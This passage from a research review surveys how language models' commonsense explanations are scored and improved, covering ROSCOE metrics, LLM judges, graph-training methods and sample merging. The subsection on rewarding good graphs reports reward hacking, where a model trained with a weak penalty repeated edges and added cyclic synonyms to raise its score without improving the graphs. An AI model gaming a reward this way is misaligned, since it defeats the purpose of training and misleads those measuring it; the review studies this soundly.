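ComPaSS is hard to use on explanations mainly because it only ranks alternatives and can't be used to classify a single sentence as sensible or not, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. A detail can change the meaning of a sentence simply because it is informative. "There is a penguin in the kitchen" and "There is a penguin in the zoo" both add a place, and no fixed threshold for the change in meaning separates sensible places from absurd ones. Someone would also have to decide which detail to remove from each sentence. The tests covered only colors, shapes, materials and short answers, so they don't show whether the method would detect a missing "not" or a car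 left at home.

### ROSCOE: scores for step-by-step explanations

An explanation with several steps can contain errors that a single sentence can't. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) developed 18 automatic scores for such explanations in *ROSCOE*, along with nine error types: grammar, factuality, hallucination, redundancy, repetition, missing step, coherency, commonsense and arithmetic. A factuality error here means getting details of the question wrong, such as a person's name. A commonsense error is a failure to use general knowledge about the world, such as the fact that all ducks are birds.

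Five experts labeled 965 explanations, most of them by GPT-3. They found commonsense errors in 85 (9%) and missing steps in 396 (41%). Fifty-eight of the 85 came from a collection of school math problems, where the label covers more than everyday knowledge. In one example, two children need ten diaper changes a day and Jordan's wife does half of them. The model correctly works out that she does five, but then adds this to ten and concludes that Jordan does 15. Many people would call this a reasoning error. A collection of stories about everyday activities had only one commonsense error in 209 explanations.

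#### How the scores work

Most of the scores compare vectors, as ComPaSS does. For each step of the explanation, a program finds the most similar sentence in the question and converts their cosine similarity to a score from 0 to 1, called the alignment. A low average alignment suggests that the explanation has gone off topic. Other scores measure how similar the steps are to each other, use a second model to estimate whether two steps contradict each other, or measure fluency.

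One score is actually called "Commonsense". It requires a reference, which is a correct explanation that a person has written. The program looks for reference steps that are missing from both the question and the generated explanation:

Commonsense score = 1 − max[(1 − *e*) × (1 − *q*)]

Here *e* is a reference step's alignment with the generated explanation, *q* is its alignment with the question, and the maximum is over all reference steps. Suppose the most neglected reference step is "All ducks are birds", with *e* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5. The score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.70. If the explanation mentioned that ducks are birds, *e* might be 0.95, and the score for that step would rise to 1 − (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.975.

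This score detects omissions. If an explanation contained every reference step and then added that ducks are mammals, its Commonsense score would not drop.

#### How well they match human judgments

Golovneva and colleagues measured agreement with the experts using a statistic called Somers' *D*. Among all pairs of explanations in which only one has a given error, *D* is the share in which the error-free explanation scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. *D* is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for a useless one.

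Without a reference, the highest *D* for any of the nine error types ranged from 0.54 to 0.82 across the five collections. Four of these values are for redundancy and one is for hallucination, so none is for commonsense errors.

For commonsense errors alone, the best statistically significant *D* without a reference was 0.275, in both the math collection and a collection about everyday situations. If no scores are tied, the error-free explanation scored higher in about 64% of pairs. In both collections, the score measured repetition. Such a score contains no information about the world, so it presumably worked because explanations that repeat themselves tend to have other faults too. The other three collections had five or fewer commonsense errors, too few to draw conclusions.

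Comparing explanations with a reference solution helped a lot. On the math problems, the Commonsense score reached a *D* of 0.72 for commonsense errors, which means it ranked about 86% of pairs correctly. Its *D* for missing steps was even higher, at 0.89. Simple word overlap with the reference had a *D* of about 0.6 for commonsense errors, so much of the benefit seems to come from having a correct solution, which people checking a new explanation rarely have.

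The scores did much better on errors that the researchers had planted in correct explanations, with a *D* above 0.9 in several collections. But the scores that need no reference often failed to detect deleted steps. This is a serious weakness, since missing steps were the most common fault in the real explanations.

A cutoff that works for one collection can also fail on another. For one of the scores, Golovneva and colleagues found that a cutoff of about 0.95 would separate repetitive explanations from the others in one collection but label almost everything in another as repetitive. Someone would have to adjust the cutoff for every new kind of explanation, using examples that people had labeled.

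Automatic scoring can also miss an error because the explanation uses the right words. One explanation in the study rejects the claim that people are standing in line on the grounds that they are "in line for beer and curry, not just standing in line". Almost any adult would notice the mistake, but ROSCOE scored the explanation 0.976 out of 1 for consistency with the question.

### Language models as judges

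A language model can also evaluate whether an explanation makes sense. This is the most flexible approach because the model can use the whole text and the situation it describes, but the results depend heavily on the model and the wording of the request.

Kauf and colleagues also asked their 7-billion-parameter models to judge the plausibility of the sentences that had been scored by probability. On pairs such as the nanny and the boy, the instruction-following version of Mistral chose the more plausible sentence 84% of the time when asked to compare the two. When it had to rate each sentence from 1 to 7, its accuracy fell to 61%. With a prompt that defined plausibility in detail and asked about one sentence at a time, its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. The other two models did no better than chance with any of the prompts, although their probabilities contained useful information.

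Those models date from 2023, and larger ones, such as the GPT-5.1 evaluator in STRIVE, are better judges.

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to grade answers about hidden preconditions in the Heuristic Override Benchmark. They gave it the question, the correct answer, the tempting wrong answer and the precondition. It agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.79, much higher than the agreement between people in most of the studies of explanations.

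### The judge that always applied the precondition

A judge can average 90% accuracy and still be almost always wrong on one type of answer. In the CORE-100 study, Li and colleagues found that a judge told about the precondition marked nearly every correct answer wrong when the precondition no longer applied.

The car-wash question shows what probably went wrong. Suppose the judge's instructions mention that the car has to be at the car wash. If the user wants to wash the car, the judge can use this fact to reject "walk". If the user only wants to buy a gift card, "walk" is correct, but a judge that applies the fact regardless of the user's goal will still reject it. The models being graded often over-apply the precondition in the same way.

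The table shows how a judge that always applied the precondition would grade the four possible answers:

| Errand | Answer | Correct grade | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car | Drive | Right | Right |
| Wash the car | Walk | Wrong | Wrong |
| Buy a gift card | Drive | Wrong | Right |
| Buy a gift card | Walk | Right | Wrong |

Such a judge would look perfect in a test that included only the first errand. In a test with both errands, it would rank the two models in the wrong order, giving full marks to a model that always recommended driving and half marks to a model that answered both correctly.

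This problem doesn't affect the CORE-100 scores, because no judge produced them. Models had to write "A" or "B" on the first line, and a simple program read the letter. At least 99.3% of each model's responses followed the format.

Judge error may explain some of the drop in accuracy reported earlier for the Heuristic Override Benchmark, where average accuracy fell by about ten points when the precondition no longer applied. A judge that had been given the precondition graded the answers to both the original and the rewritten prompts. It also had the correct answer, and it accepted about three-quarters of the responses to the rewritten prompts, but Li and colleagues describe this kind of grading as fragile.

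#### Designing a better grader

The most direct fix is to give the judge the correct action for the exact case it is grading and leave out the general precondition. People should decide what the correct action is. If the task is to choose between a few actions, a fixed answer format makes a judge unnecessary.

However, a program that checks only the choice in a fixed-format answer ignores the reasons, so it would give full marks even to Sonar's argument about calories and pollution. A person or a judge model still has to grade the explanation, and the judge model must itself be tested.

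That test should include cases with and without the precondition, and both good and bad explanations for each. Researchers should report the judge's agreement with people separately for each combination. If good explanations for cases without the precondition make up only a tenth of the test, a judge could reject all of them, grade everything else correctly and still agree with people 90% of the time.

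## Can training reduce the errors?

Training can reduce the errors, but by less than the published scores suggest. In studies from 2022 and 2023, the best training methods raised the semantic accuracy (SeCA) of explanation graphs by about 8 to 13 points. Most of that gain usually came from improvements in form, such as fewer disconnected graphs. The clearest improvement in meaning came from training on human-written graphs that other people had rejected. In newer models, gains in everyday reasoning carried over to some related tasks but were small or absent on others.

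### Good and bad versions of a graph

Ordinary fine-tuning uses only correct graphs. It makes the right relation more probable but doesn't specifically target plausible wrong ones, such as "not causes" where "causes" belongs. In 2022, Saha and colleagues tried to address this by making new good and bad versions of the 2,368 human-written training graphs.

To make a good version, a program took the concepts that appear in neither the belief nor the argument and replaced their words with close synonyms. It did not change the edges, so each new graph has the same shape as the original. Even the good versions contain some noise. In one, "loss of jobs" became "going of business", which barely makes sense.

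The bad versions came from three sources:

- Broken form (7,522 graphs). The program removed an edge so that the graph fell apart, added an edge that created a cycle, did both, or removed a concept so that fewer than two remained from the belief or the argument.
- Swapped relations (2,368 graphs). The program picked some edges at random and gave them other relations from the permitted list. Some swaps must have been harmless. For example, one human-written graph contains "cosmetic surgery; is a; risky", and "has property" would be a better relation there.
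- Rejected human drafts (1,336 graphs). These are the ExplaGraphs drafts that verifiers sent back for repair, so their faults are in meaning and not in form.

### Two ways to learn from them

Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. The usual loss for learning from a correct graph is:

*L*<sub>CE</sub> = −Σ log *P*(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> | earlier tokens, *x*)

Here *x* is the belief, argument and stance, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the token at position *i* in the correct graph, and *P* is the probability the model assigns to that token. The sum covers all positions.

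The max-margin method adds a penalty when a bad graph's tokens are too probable compared with the correct ones:

*L*<sub>MM</sub> = Σ max(0, log *P*(*n*<sub>*i*</sub> | earlier tokens, *x*) − log *P*(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> | earlier tokens, *x*) + *β*)

*n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the token at position *i* in the bad graph, and *β* is the margin by which the correct token should win. The "earlier tokens" are those of the graph in question. The total loss is *L*<sub>CE</sub> + *αL*<sub>MM</sub>, where *α* sets the weight of the penalty. Saha and colleagues set both *α* and *β* to 1. (Their paper prints the two probabilities in the opposite order, which would punish the model for preferring the correct graph, so this is presumably a misprint.)

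Suppose the model gives the correct token, "causes", a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one, "not causes", 0.3, treating each as one token. The penalty is log 0.3 − log 0.4 + 1, or about 0.71. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, the expression becomes negative and the penalty drops to zero. With a margin of 1, the penalty reaches zero once the correct token is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. The comparison is cruder when a bad graph has an extra or missing edge, because the tokens after that point no longer line up.

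The other method, InfoNCE, compares whole graphs. It averages the hidden states of a graph's tokens in T5's last layer, which gives one vector per graph. The correct graph's vector should be close to that of its synonym version and far from those of the bad versions:

*L*<sub>CL</sub> = −log [ e<sup>sim(*h*<sub>g</sub>, *h*<sub>p</sub>)/*τ*</sup> / (e<sup>sim(*h*<sub>g</sub>, *h*<sub>p</sub>)/*τ*</sup> + Σ e<sup>sim(*h*<sub>g</sub>, *h*<sub>*j*</sub>)/*τ*</sup>) ]

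The vectors *h*<sub>g</sub>, *h*<sub>p</sub> and *h*<sub>*j*</sub> represent the correct graph, its synonym version and the *j*th bad graph. The sum covers all the bad graphs, and "sim" is cosine similarity. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar bad graphs. The total loss is *L*<sub>CE</sub> + *αL*<sub>CL</sub>, this time with *α* set to 0.1.

Suppose *τ* is 0.5, the synonym version has a similarity of 0.9 to the correct graph, and two bad graphs have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2.

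- Synonym version: e<sup>0.9/0.5</sup> = e<sup>1.8</sup> ≈ 6.05
- Near miss: e<sup>0.8/0.5</sup> = e<sup>1.6</sup> ≈ 4.95
- Obvious failure: e<sup>0.2/0.5</sup> = e<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 1.49

The loss is −log(6.05 / 12.49) ≈ 0.73. If training pushes the near miss down to a similarity of 0.2 as well, the loss drops to 0.40. The obvious failure contributes much less to the loss, so the model learns less from it.

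### How much the graphs improved

Saha and colleagues applied both methods to T5-large. They also tried two simpler methods. The first added the synonym versions to the training data. In the second, generate-and-refine, a second T5 model, trained on both good and bad versions of graphs, rewrote the first model's graph. The table shows the test-set results. The last column is again calculated from the published scores.

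| Training | StCA | SeCA | Well-formed graphs failing on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.0 | 34.7 | 32% |
| Generate-and-refine | 52.5 | 37.7 | 28% |
| Synonym versions added | 54.5 | 41.5 | 24% |
| Max-margin | 56.7 | 43.5 | 23% |
| InfoNCE | 60.5 | 42.5 | 30% |

Max-margin and InfoNCE gave T5 nearly equal SeCA scores, but InfoNCE mostly helped it produce more well-formed graphs. Those graphs failed on meaning nearly as often as before. The same happened with BART-large, where InfoNCE raised SeCA from 22.2 to 26.3 but left the failure rate among well-formed graphs at 35%. One possible reason is that InfoNCE averages over all of a graph's tokens, so a single wrong relation may barely change the average. Saha and colleagues instead suspect that the cause is the synonym versions, which all have the same shape as the originals.

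Generate-and-refine helped least because the second model left most graphs nearly unchanged. Unlike the human editors, it also couldn't skip graphs that were already correct, so it could make them worse.

Adding knowledge made little difference. Saha and colleagues first trained T5 on everyday facts from ATOMIC 2020 and then applied the max-margin method. SeCA rose from 43.5 to 45.0, but the failure rate on meaning stayed at about 23%. Either T5 didn't learn much from the facts or it didn't use them when writing graphs.

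People also preferred the max-margin graphs. For 150 items on which both models had the right stance and a well-formed graph, a majority of three raters chose the max-margin graph 43% of the time and the ordinary T5 graph 30%. They found the two similar in 22% of cases, and the rest had no majority. This comparison is useful because it isolates meaning and doesn't depend on the SeCA classifier. Saha and colleagues report the lead, about 65 graphs to 45, as statistically significant, but a two-sided sign test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the result is borderline.

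### Why rejected drafts were the most useful

Saha and colleagues added the bad graphs to the max-margin training one source at a time to find out which ones mattered. These scores are lower than those in the previous table because they are from the development set.

| Bad graphs used | StCA | SeCA | Well-formed graphs failing on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 31.6 | 32% |
| Broken form | 50.2 | 34.1 | 32% |
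| Broken form and swapped relations | 50.7 | 35.1 | 31% |
| All three, including rejected drafts | 49.5 | 38.4 | 22% |

Almost all the improvement in meaning appeared when the rejected drafts were added, although they make up only 12% of the bad graphs. Saha and colleagues attribute this to how subtle and varied human mistakes are. Randomly swapping a relation often produces an edge that no model would be likely to write, such as "loss of jobs; is a; humane". The people who wrote the rejected drafts, by contrast, thought they were good enough to submit. A draft's fault may also lie in the argument as a whole, and swapping relations one edge at a time is unlikely to reproduce that kind of fault.

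Another possible explanation is that a model trained on rejected drafts may learn to avoid what the SeCA classifier marks as incorrect, which isn't quite the same as learning to make sense. This could happen because the classifier learned what "incorrect" means partly from the verifiers' labels. The raters' preference for max-margin graphs makes this less worrying, but they didn't compare models trained with and without the rejected drafts. Each row also comes from one training run, and the study didn't test the rejected drafts alone.

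Saha and colleagues then tried to generate more of these drafts automatically. They trained a T5 model to write the kind of edges that editors had removed, inserted these edges into correct graphs, and filtered the results. With the better of two filters, SeCA rose from 38.4 to 40.2. The failure rate on meaning didn't improve (23%), so the extra drafts seem to have helped mainly with form.

### Practice on synthetic graphs

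A program can make millions of explanation graphs, far more than the few thousand that people wrote. In *Explanation Graph Generation via Generative Pre-training over Synthetic Graphs*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2023) trained BART-large on program-made graphs before fine-tuning it on ExplaGraphs, a method they call EG3P.

The program works backward from the answer, a concept picked at random from ConceptNet. It finds triples that lead to the answer, adding up to two at each step, and then writes a question to fit the finished graph. Suppose the graph is "running; causes; thirst" and "thirst; causes; drinking". A normal question would be, roughly, "What is caused by the thing that running causes?" An easy version lists the same clues without forming a proper question, and a hard version mentions only "running" and the first "causes".

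BART's input contains all the triples it needs, shuffled together with irrelevant ones, so the model has to pick out the right ones and put them in order rather than recall them. This is good practice for turning a question into a graph, but a less direct way to teach everyday facts.

On the development set, StCA rose from 36.4 to 49.0 and SeCA from 26.1 to 37.4, while the failure rate on meaning fell only from 28% to 24%. On the test set, EG3P's SeCA was 31.3, compared with 22.2 for the plain BART-large model that Saha and colleagues trained. EG3P's failure rate on meaning was slightly higher (38% against 35%), so its whole gain came from better form.

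Cui and colleagues also tried a simpler exercise with individual triples, in which BART had to fill in a missing concept or relation. This produced fewer well-formed graphs (StCA 40.5) than EG3P did, but only 21% of the well-formed graphs failed on meaning, compared with 24% for EG3P. With about 160 well-formed graphs, that difference could easily be chance. Still, the results hint that learning facts and learning to write graphs are separate problems.

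The benefit of EG3P carried over to new questions. After fine-tuning on ExplaGraphs, the model wrote graphs for CommonsenseQA and for OpenbookQA, a test of elementary science, without seeing example graphs for either. People judged 39.5% of the CommonsenseQA graphs correct, compared with 29.0% without practice on synthetic graphs. For OpenbookQA, the figures were 46.0% and 34.0%, so more than half of the graphs were still wrong on both tests. These human judgments of meaning are better evidence than SeCA, although Cui and colleagues don't say how many graphs people checked.

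### Rewarding good graphs

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own outputs, receives a score for each, and adjusts its probabilities to earn higher scores. Han and colleagues applied this to FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter relative of T5, after ordinary fine-tuning. Each output's score, or reward, had two parts:

*R* = *w* × *R*<sub>model</sub>(*x*, *y*) + (1 − *w*) × *R*<sub>match</sub>(*y*, *y*′)

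Here *x* is the belief and argument, *y* is the model's output, *y*′ is the human-written reference, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. *R*<sub>model</sub> comes from a reward model, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to score human-written graphs higher than those from the fine-tuned FLAN-T5. *R*<sub>match</sub> measures how close in meaning the generated triples are to the reference triples.

The model could earn high rewards by drifting into strange outputs that happen to score well, so training also subtracts a penalty:

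Objective = average of *R* − *k* × KL

KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the initial fine-tuned model, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. Han and colleagues got the best results with *k* = 0.3.

| Reward | StCA | SeCA | Well-formed graphs failing on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 47.0 | 35.2 | 25% |
| Reward model only | 57.5 | 44.5 | 23% |
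| Match with reference only | 59.5 | 46.7 | 22% |
| Weighted average (*w* = 0.9) | 56.0 | 42.5 | 24% |
| Plain sum | 61.8 | 48.5 | 22% |

The best score, 48.5, came from adding the two parts without the formula's weights. Han and colleagues suspect that weighting weakens both rewards. That is plausible, because a weighted average is smaller than a sum while the penalty stays the same, so the model can change less. A weight of 0.9 also leaves only a tenth of the total weight for the match with the reference, which was the more effective reward by itself. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

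About 11 points of the 13-point gain in SeCA came from more graphs being well-formed. SeCA would still have reached about 46 if the share of well-formed graphs failing on meaning had stayed at 25%.

#### Reward hacking

With a weak penalty (*k* = 0.1), the rewards kept rising but the graphs scored worse than at 0.3. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task better. For the belief that cosmetic surgery should be banned, the model wrote "cosmetic surgery; is a; dangerous" and "dangerous; desires; banned", then repeated both. It also added cosmetic surgery and plastic surgery as synonyms of each other, which creates a cycle. A strong penalty avoids this, but at *k* = 1.0 the model hardly changed.

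Some repetition remained even at 0.3. One graph ends with "entrapment; synonym of; entrapment", which is true but useless.

A subtler problem is that the reward model always treated the human-written graph as the better one, although Han and colleagues' assessors often ranked that graph last. Both parts of the reward therefore favor graphs that resemble human-written ones, even in their oddities. For example, even the model trained at 0.3 produced "Dangerous; desires; banned", which is nonsense if read literally but imitates the way people used "desires" in the collection.

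In the same 200 rankings, assessors put the graph from reinforcement learning first 67 times and the one from fine-tuning alone first 46 times. The average ranks were close, at 1.98 and 2.08, and the assessors agreed with each other only slightly. They may have noticed an improvement, but a much smaller one than the rise in SeCA.

### Development scores and test scores

Han and colleagues' 48.5 is from the development set and Saha and colleagues' 43.5 is from the test set, so the two scores are not directly comparable. There is no simple way to convert between them, because the max-margin model scored five points higher on the test set than on the development set, while EG3P scored six points lower. Han and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength using development scores, which probably inflates their best result slightly.

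On the development set, SeCA was 38.4 for max-margin, 37.4 for EG3P and 48.5 for reinforcement learning. These scores don't show which method is best, since each study started from a different model and FLAN-T5-XXL is about 14 times the size of T5-large. When Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a FLAN-T5 model about as large as T5-large, SeCA rose only from 13.1 to 16.3.

### Newer models and untrained tasks

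No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated these experiments with a current model. The closest studies train newer models to write plausible everyday sentences or answer questions about everyday events. They also test whether the gains carry over beyond one collection, which matters more for a general chatbot than the score on that collection.

In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026) trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on the CommonGen task, which is to combine a few given words in one sentence. To make the training data, they had a larger Qwen model write candidate sentences, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score each one's plausibility, and discarded the worst. From the rest, they picked sentences that were both plausible and varied. The final dataset, CommonSyn, has about 83,000 sentences.

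After training, GPT-4o judged 47.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences on the trained task at least as good as human-written ones, up from 19.0% before. Part of this gain is style, since the untrained model was wordy and the judge's instructions favored short sentences. But some of the sentences also made more sense. Given the words "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch", the trained model had a person throw the frisbee and the dog catch it.

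The next table shows how the same Llama model did on tasks it hadn't been trained for. For the writing tasks, the figures are the percentage of outputs that GPT-4o judged at least as good as a human's. For the questions, they are average accuracy on three tests.

| Untrained task | Before training | Trained on human-written sentences | Trained on CommonSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why a statement is nonsensical | 75.3 | 41.7 | 78.9 |
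| Suggest a plausible explanation for events | 54.6 | 25.9 | 61.1 |
| Write the ending of a short story | 87.2 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
| Answer everyday questions | 63.8 | 60.1 | 63.7 |

CommonSyn also brought modest gains in writing explanations, but none in answering questions. Training on the human-written sentences seriously harmed the results, and Zhang and colleagues found many commonsense violations in the models' output. They criticize the original collection for near-duplicates and incomplete sentences. This is compatible with the finding about rejected human drafts, because Saha and colleagues used flawed human writing as examples of what to avoid, while the model here learned to imitate it.

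In *Com²*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on 8,386 multiple-choice questions about the likely consequences of everyday events. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated the benchmark's chains of events, and the most likely outcome counted as correct. Training helped a lot with new questions of the same kind but much less with questions about detective stories. There, the gain was largest on questions with several correct options. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the untrained models had trouble with that format, so part of the gain may have little to do with everyday reasoning.

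*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) used reinforcement learning on CommonsenseQA, with added noise to protect private training data. Measured accuracy rose by 24.7 points, but most of the apparent gain was due to answer format. The scoring program had recognized an answer in only 64% of the untrained model's responses, partly because it treated discussion of several options as conflicting answers. With fairer scoring of the final answers, accuracy still rose from 66.7% to 71.5%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers did just as well.

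#### Does reinforcement learning generalize?

Developers now use reinforcement learning mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as math and programming. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that models trained this way generalize poorly to broader reasoning, and proposes scoring open-ended answers with a reward model instead. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the effects depend more on the subject than researchers had assumed. How well the training generalizes is still actively debated, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

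Gains from training in social reasoning can fail to carry over to new tests. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained small models to work out what people in a story know or believe. The models improved greatly on the kinds of questions used in training. On OpenToM, a test left out of training, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. One model's score on another unfamiliar test fell from 27% to 14.5%.

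Two other results are more encouraging. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained models on questions that a program had generated from simple rules. The models then did better on real questions that require combining several facts, although the two sets of questions shared no facts. This supports the idea behind EG3P that a model can learn to connect facts separately from learning the facts themselves. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that what a model learned through reinforcement learning carried over reliably to new contexts if its earlier training had included those contexts at least a little. Current models' training data presumably includes plenty about cars and car washes, so they may meet this condition for everyday plans.

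Explanations are harder to reward than answers because no program can check whether they make sense. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) uses a small model to score how close an explanation is in meaning to a reference text. This takes less compute than using a large model as a judge and is more flexible than counting shared words. But like Han and colleagues' matching score, it rewards resemblance, so an explanation can score well while leaving out the essential fact.

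No published study seems to have trained a model specifically on hidden preconditions. Training data for this would have to include cases where the precondition doesn't apply, because half of the 14 models that Li, Krishnan and Padman tested already tended to apply preconditions too broadly.

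## Can the errors be reduced without retraining the model?

The errors can be reduced without retraining, although some methods work only on certain kinds of error. In a 2024 study, merging ten sampled explanation graphs into one raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's semantic accuracy (SeCA) from 7.6 to 17.7. In a 2022 study, a program that enforced simple rules about everyday objects raised two models' accuracy by 16 to 20 points. Prompts that tell a model to check preconditions have produced large gains in tests where every question contains a trap, but in the test with the best-matched controls, only one of 12 planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement.

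All of these methods work on the prompt or the outputs without changing the model's parameters. The evaluator feedback in STRIVE does too, though much of its gain may come from using the same model to give the feedback and score the results.

### Writing the graph as program code

In the usual ExplaGraphs format, a graph is a string of bracketed triples, which resembles very little of the text that models learn from. Madaan and colleagues' 2022 method, CoCoGen, asks for Python code instead, because training data contains a great deal of it. A small graph in this style could look like this:

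```python
class ExplanationGraph:
    def __init__(self):
        # concepts
        farming = "factory farming"
        feeding = "feeding millions"
        necessary = "necessary"
        banned = "banned"

        # edges
        add_edge(farming, feeding, "used for")
        add_edge(farming, necessary, "has context")
        add_edge(necessary, banned, "not desires")
```

The graph shows why "Factory farming feeds millions" supports the belief that factory farming should not be banned. The last two edges come from the human-written graph for this item, and the first was made up for this example. The layout follows a class that Nair and Wang print for a related task. A simple program can read the edges from the text, so nobody has to run the code.

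Switching from plain text to code roughly doubled GPT-3's SeCA but left its structural accuracy (StCA) unchanged, so the share of well-formed graphs that failed on meaning dropped from 78% to 53%. This is a little surprising, because code seems more likely to help with structure than with meaning. Declaring each concept once and reusing its name should make it easier to keep a graph connected.

Nair and Wang later got a less encouraging result with CoCoGen's format. GPT-3.5 Turbo's SeCA was 7.6 in their tests, not far above the 4.3 that Han and colleagues got from plain text. Nair and Wang's prompts also contained 30 solved examples instead of at most six, and they supplied the stance, which Han and colleagues' models had to predict. Both advantages could have raised the score, so the code format may have contributed little to the difference.

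A model writing code still generates one token after another and can't go back to change earlier ones. Suppose that, in the fast-food case, a model declares "fast food" and "salads" as concepts but omits McDonald's. The edges that follow will probably link the concepts already declared, so the explanation will leave out McDonald's again.

### Merging several graphs

For a question with one short answer, a common way to reduce random mistakes is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. This method, called self-consistency, doesn't work directly on graphs because sampled graphs are rarely identical. Nair and Wang's method, MIDGARD, instead counts how often each part of a graph appears across the samples.

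MIDGARD looks for the merged graph that needs the least editing to turn it into the samples. If turning it into one sample means adding *a* edges and deleting *d* edges, the cost for that sample is:

*λa* + (1 − *λ*)*d*

The weight *λ* is between 0 and 1, and the best merged graph has the lowest average cost. Leaving cycles aside, the program can decide on each edge separately. Suppose an edge appears in a share *p* of the samples. Including it costs (1 − *λ*)(1 − *p*) on average, because the program must delete it for every sample that lacks it. Leaving it out costs *λp*, because the program must add it for every sample that has it. Including the edge is cheaper when

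(1 − *λ*)(1 − *p*) < *λp*

which simplifies to *p* > 1 − *λ*. With *λ* = 0.6, an edge has to appear in more than 40% of the samples. For ten samples, the costs work out as follows:

- An edge in five samples costs 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to include and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to leave out, so it stays.
- An edge in three samples costs 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to include and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to leave out, so it goes.

Nair and Wang's program sets *λ* by testing values on the solved examples in the prompt. If the remaining edges would form a cycle, a solver drops those that lower the total cost least.

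The threshold applies to the link between two concepts, not to the relation. The merged edge gets the most frequent relation among the samples that contain the link. Suppose five of ten graphs link fast food and salads, two of them with "has context" and the other three each with a different relation. The merged graph would then contain "fast food; has context; salads", although only two of the ten samples did.

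The table shows the results on 396 development-set items from ExplaGraphs. As before, the last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Method | StCA | SeCA | Well-formed graphs failing on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | One graph | 23.7 | 7.6 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ten graphs merged | 30.3 | 17.7 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ten merged, cycles allowed | 12.9 | 2.5 | 81% |
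| Code Llama | One graph | 36.6 | 12.4 | 66% |
| Code Llama | Ten graphs merged | 39.4 | 20.2 | 49% |
| Code Llama | Ten merged, cycles allowed | 21.2 | 12.6 | 41% |

Most of the gain from merging came from improvements in meaning. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate on meaning had stayed at 68%, the extra well-formed graphs would have raised its SeCA only to about 10. With training, most of the gain usually came from improvements in form. Even after merging, about four-fifths of the items failed, and the judgments of meaning come from the same imperfect classifier.

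With a simple majority vote (*λ* = 0.5), GPT-3.5 Turbo's SeCA dropped to only 1.6, and Code Llama's merged graphs were empty because no edge appeared in more than half of its samples. MIDGARD therefore works for Code Llama by keeping edges that only a minority of the samples contain.

#### Mistakes that survive the vote

Merging removes mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but not those the model repeats. If a model wrote "fast food; has context; salads" in six of ten graphs, the merged graph would keep it. Nair and Wang saw a related limit when they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract facts from short texts. Its samples were so similar that merging barely improved the scores.

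Current models seem to repeat their errors about hidden preconditions when asked the same question again. In the CORE-100 tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 over-applied preconditions in 31% of its individual answers and missed them in 8%. Voting would have removed almost none of these errors, because taking the model's most frequent answer out of seven would still have left it over-applying preconditions in 29 of the 100 scenarios and missing them in 8.

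Merging is also better at removing wrong edges than at restoring missing ones. Nair and Wang ran three tests in which a model had to find which statements in a text support or attack others. Across them, merging removed 22% of the reversed edges and 9% of the spurious ones, but restored only 3% of the missing ones. It can restore a missing edge only if enough of the samples contain it. On ExplaGraphs, scores kept rising with the number of samples, but merging even ten samples requires generating ten graphs to get one.

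### Enforcing everyday rules

A program can check whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other, instead of comparing several attempts at the same output. In *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) tried this on answers about the parts of 100 objects, such as eggs, trees and flashlights.

For each object, three crowd workers drew graphs of how its parts relate, for example that a tree's trunk is above its roots. A program then expanded the 2,752 relations they drew into 11,720 true-or-false questions. From the tree example, it would produce "the roots are below the trunk" (true) and "the roots are above the trunk" (false).

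Gu and colleagues tested a December 2022 version of GPT-3 and Macaw, a question-answering model based on T5, on the questions. GPT-3 answered 53.8% correctly and Macaw 59.5%. Answering "true" to every question would have been correct 59% of the time.

The answers also contradicted each other. GPT-3 accepted both that an egg's shell surrounds the yolk and that the yolk surrounds the shell. To measure this, Gu and colleagues used four kinds of rule:

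- **Symmetric.** If A is next to B, then B is next to A.
- **Asymmetric.** If A surrounds B, then B does not surround A.
- **Inverse.** If A is above B, then B is below A.
- **Transitive.** If A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C.

Where a rule applied, GPT-3's answers broke it in 43% of cases and Macaw's in 19%. GPT-3 did worst on inverse and symmetric relations, and Macaw on asymmetric ones.

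#### How the solver repairs an egg

The repair program starts from the model's confidence in each statement, which is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". A solver then looks for the set of answers that keeps as much of this confidence as possible without breaking any rule.

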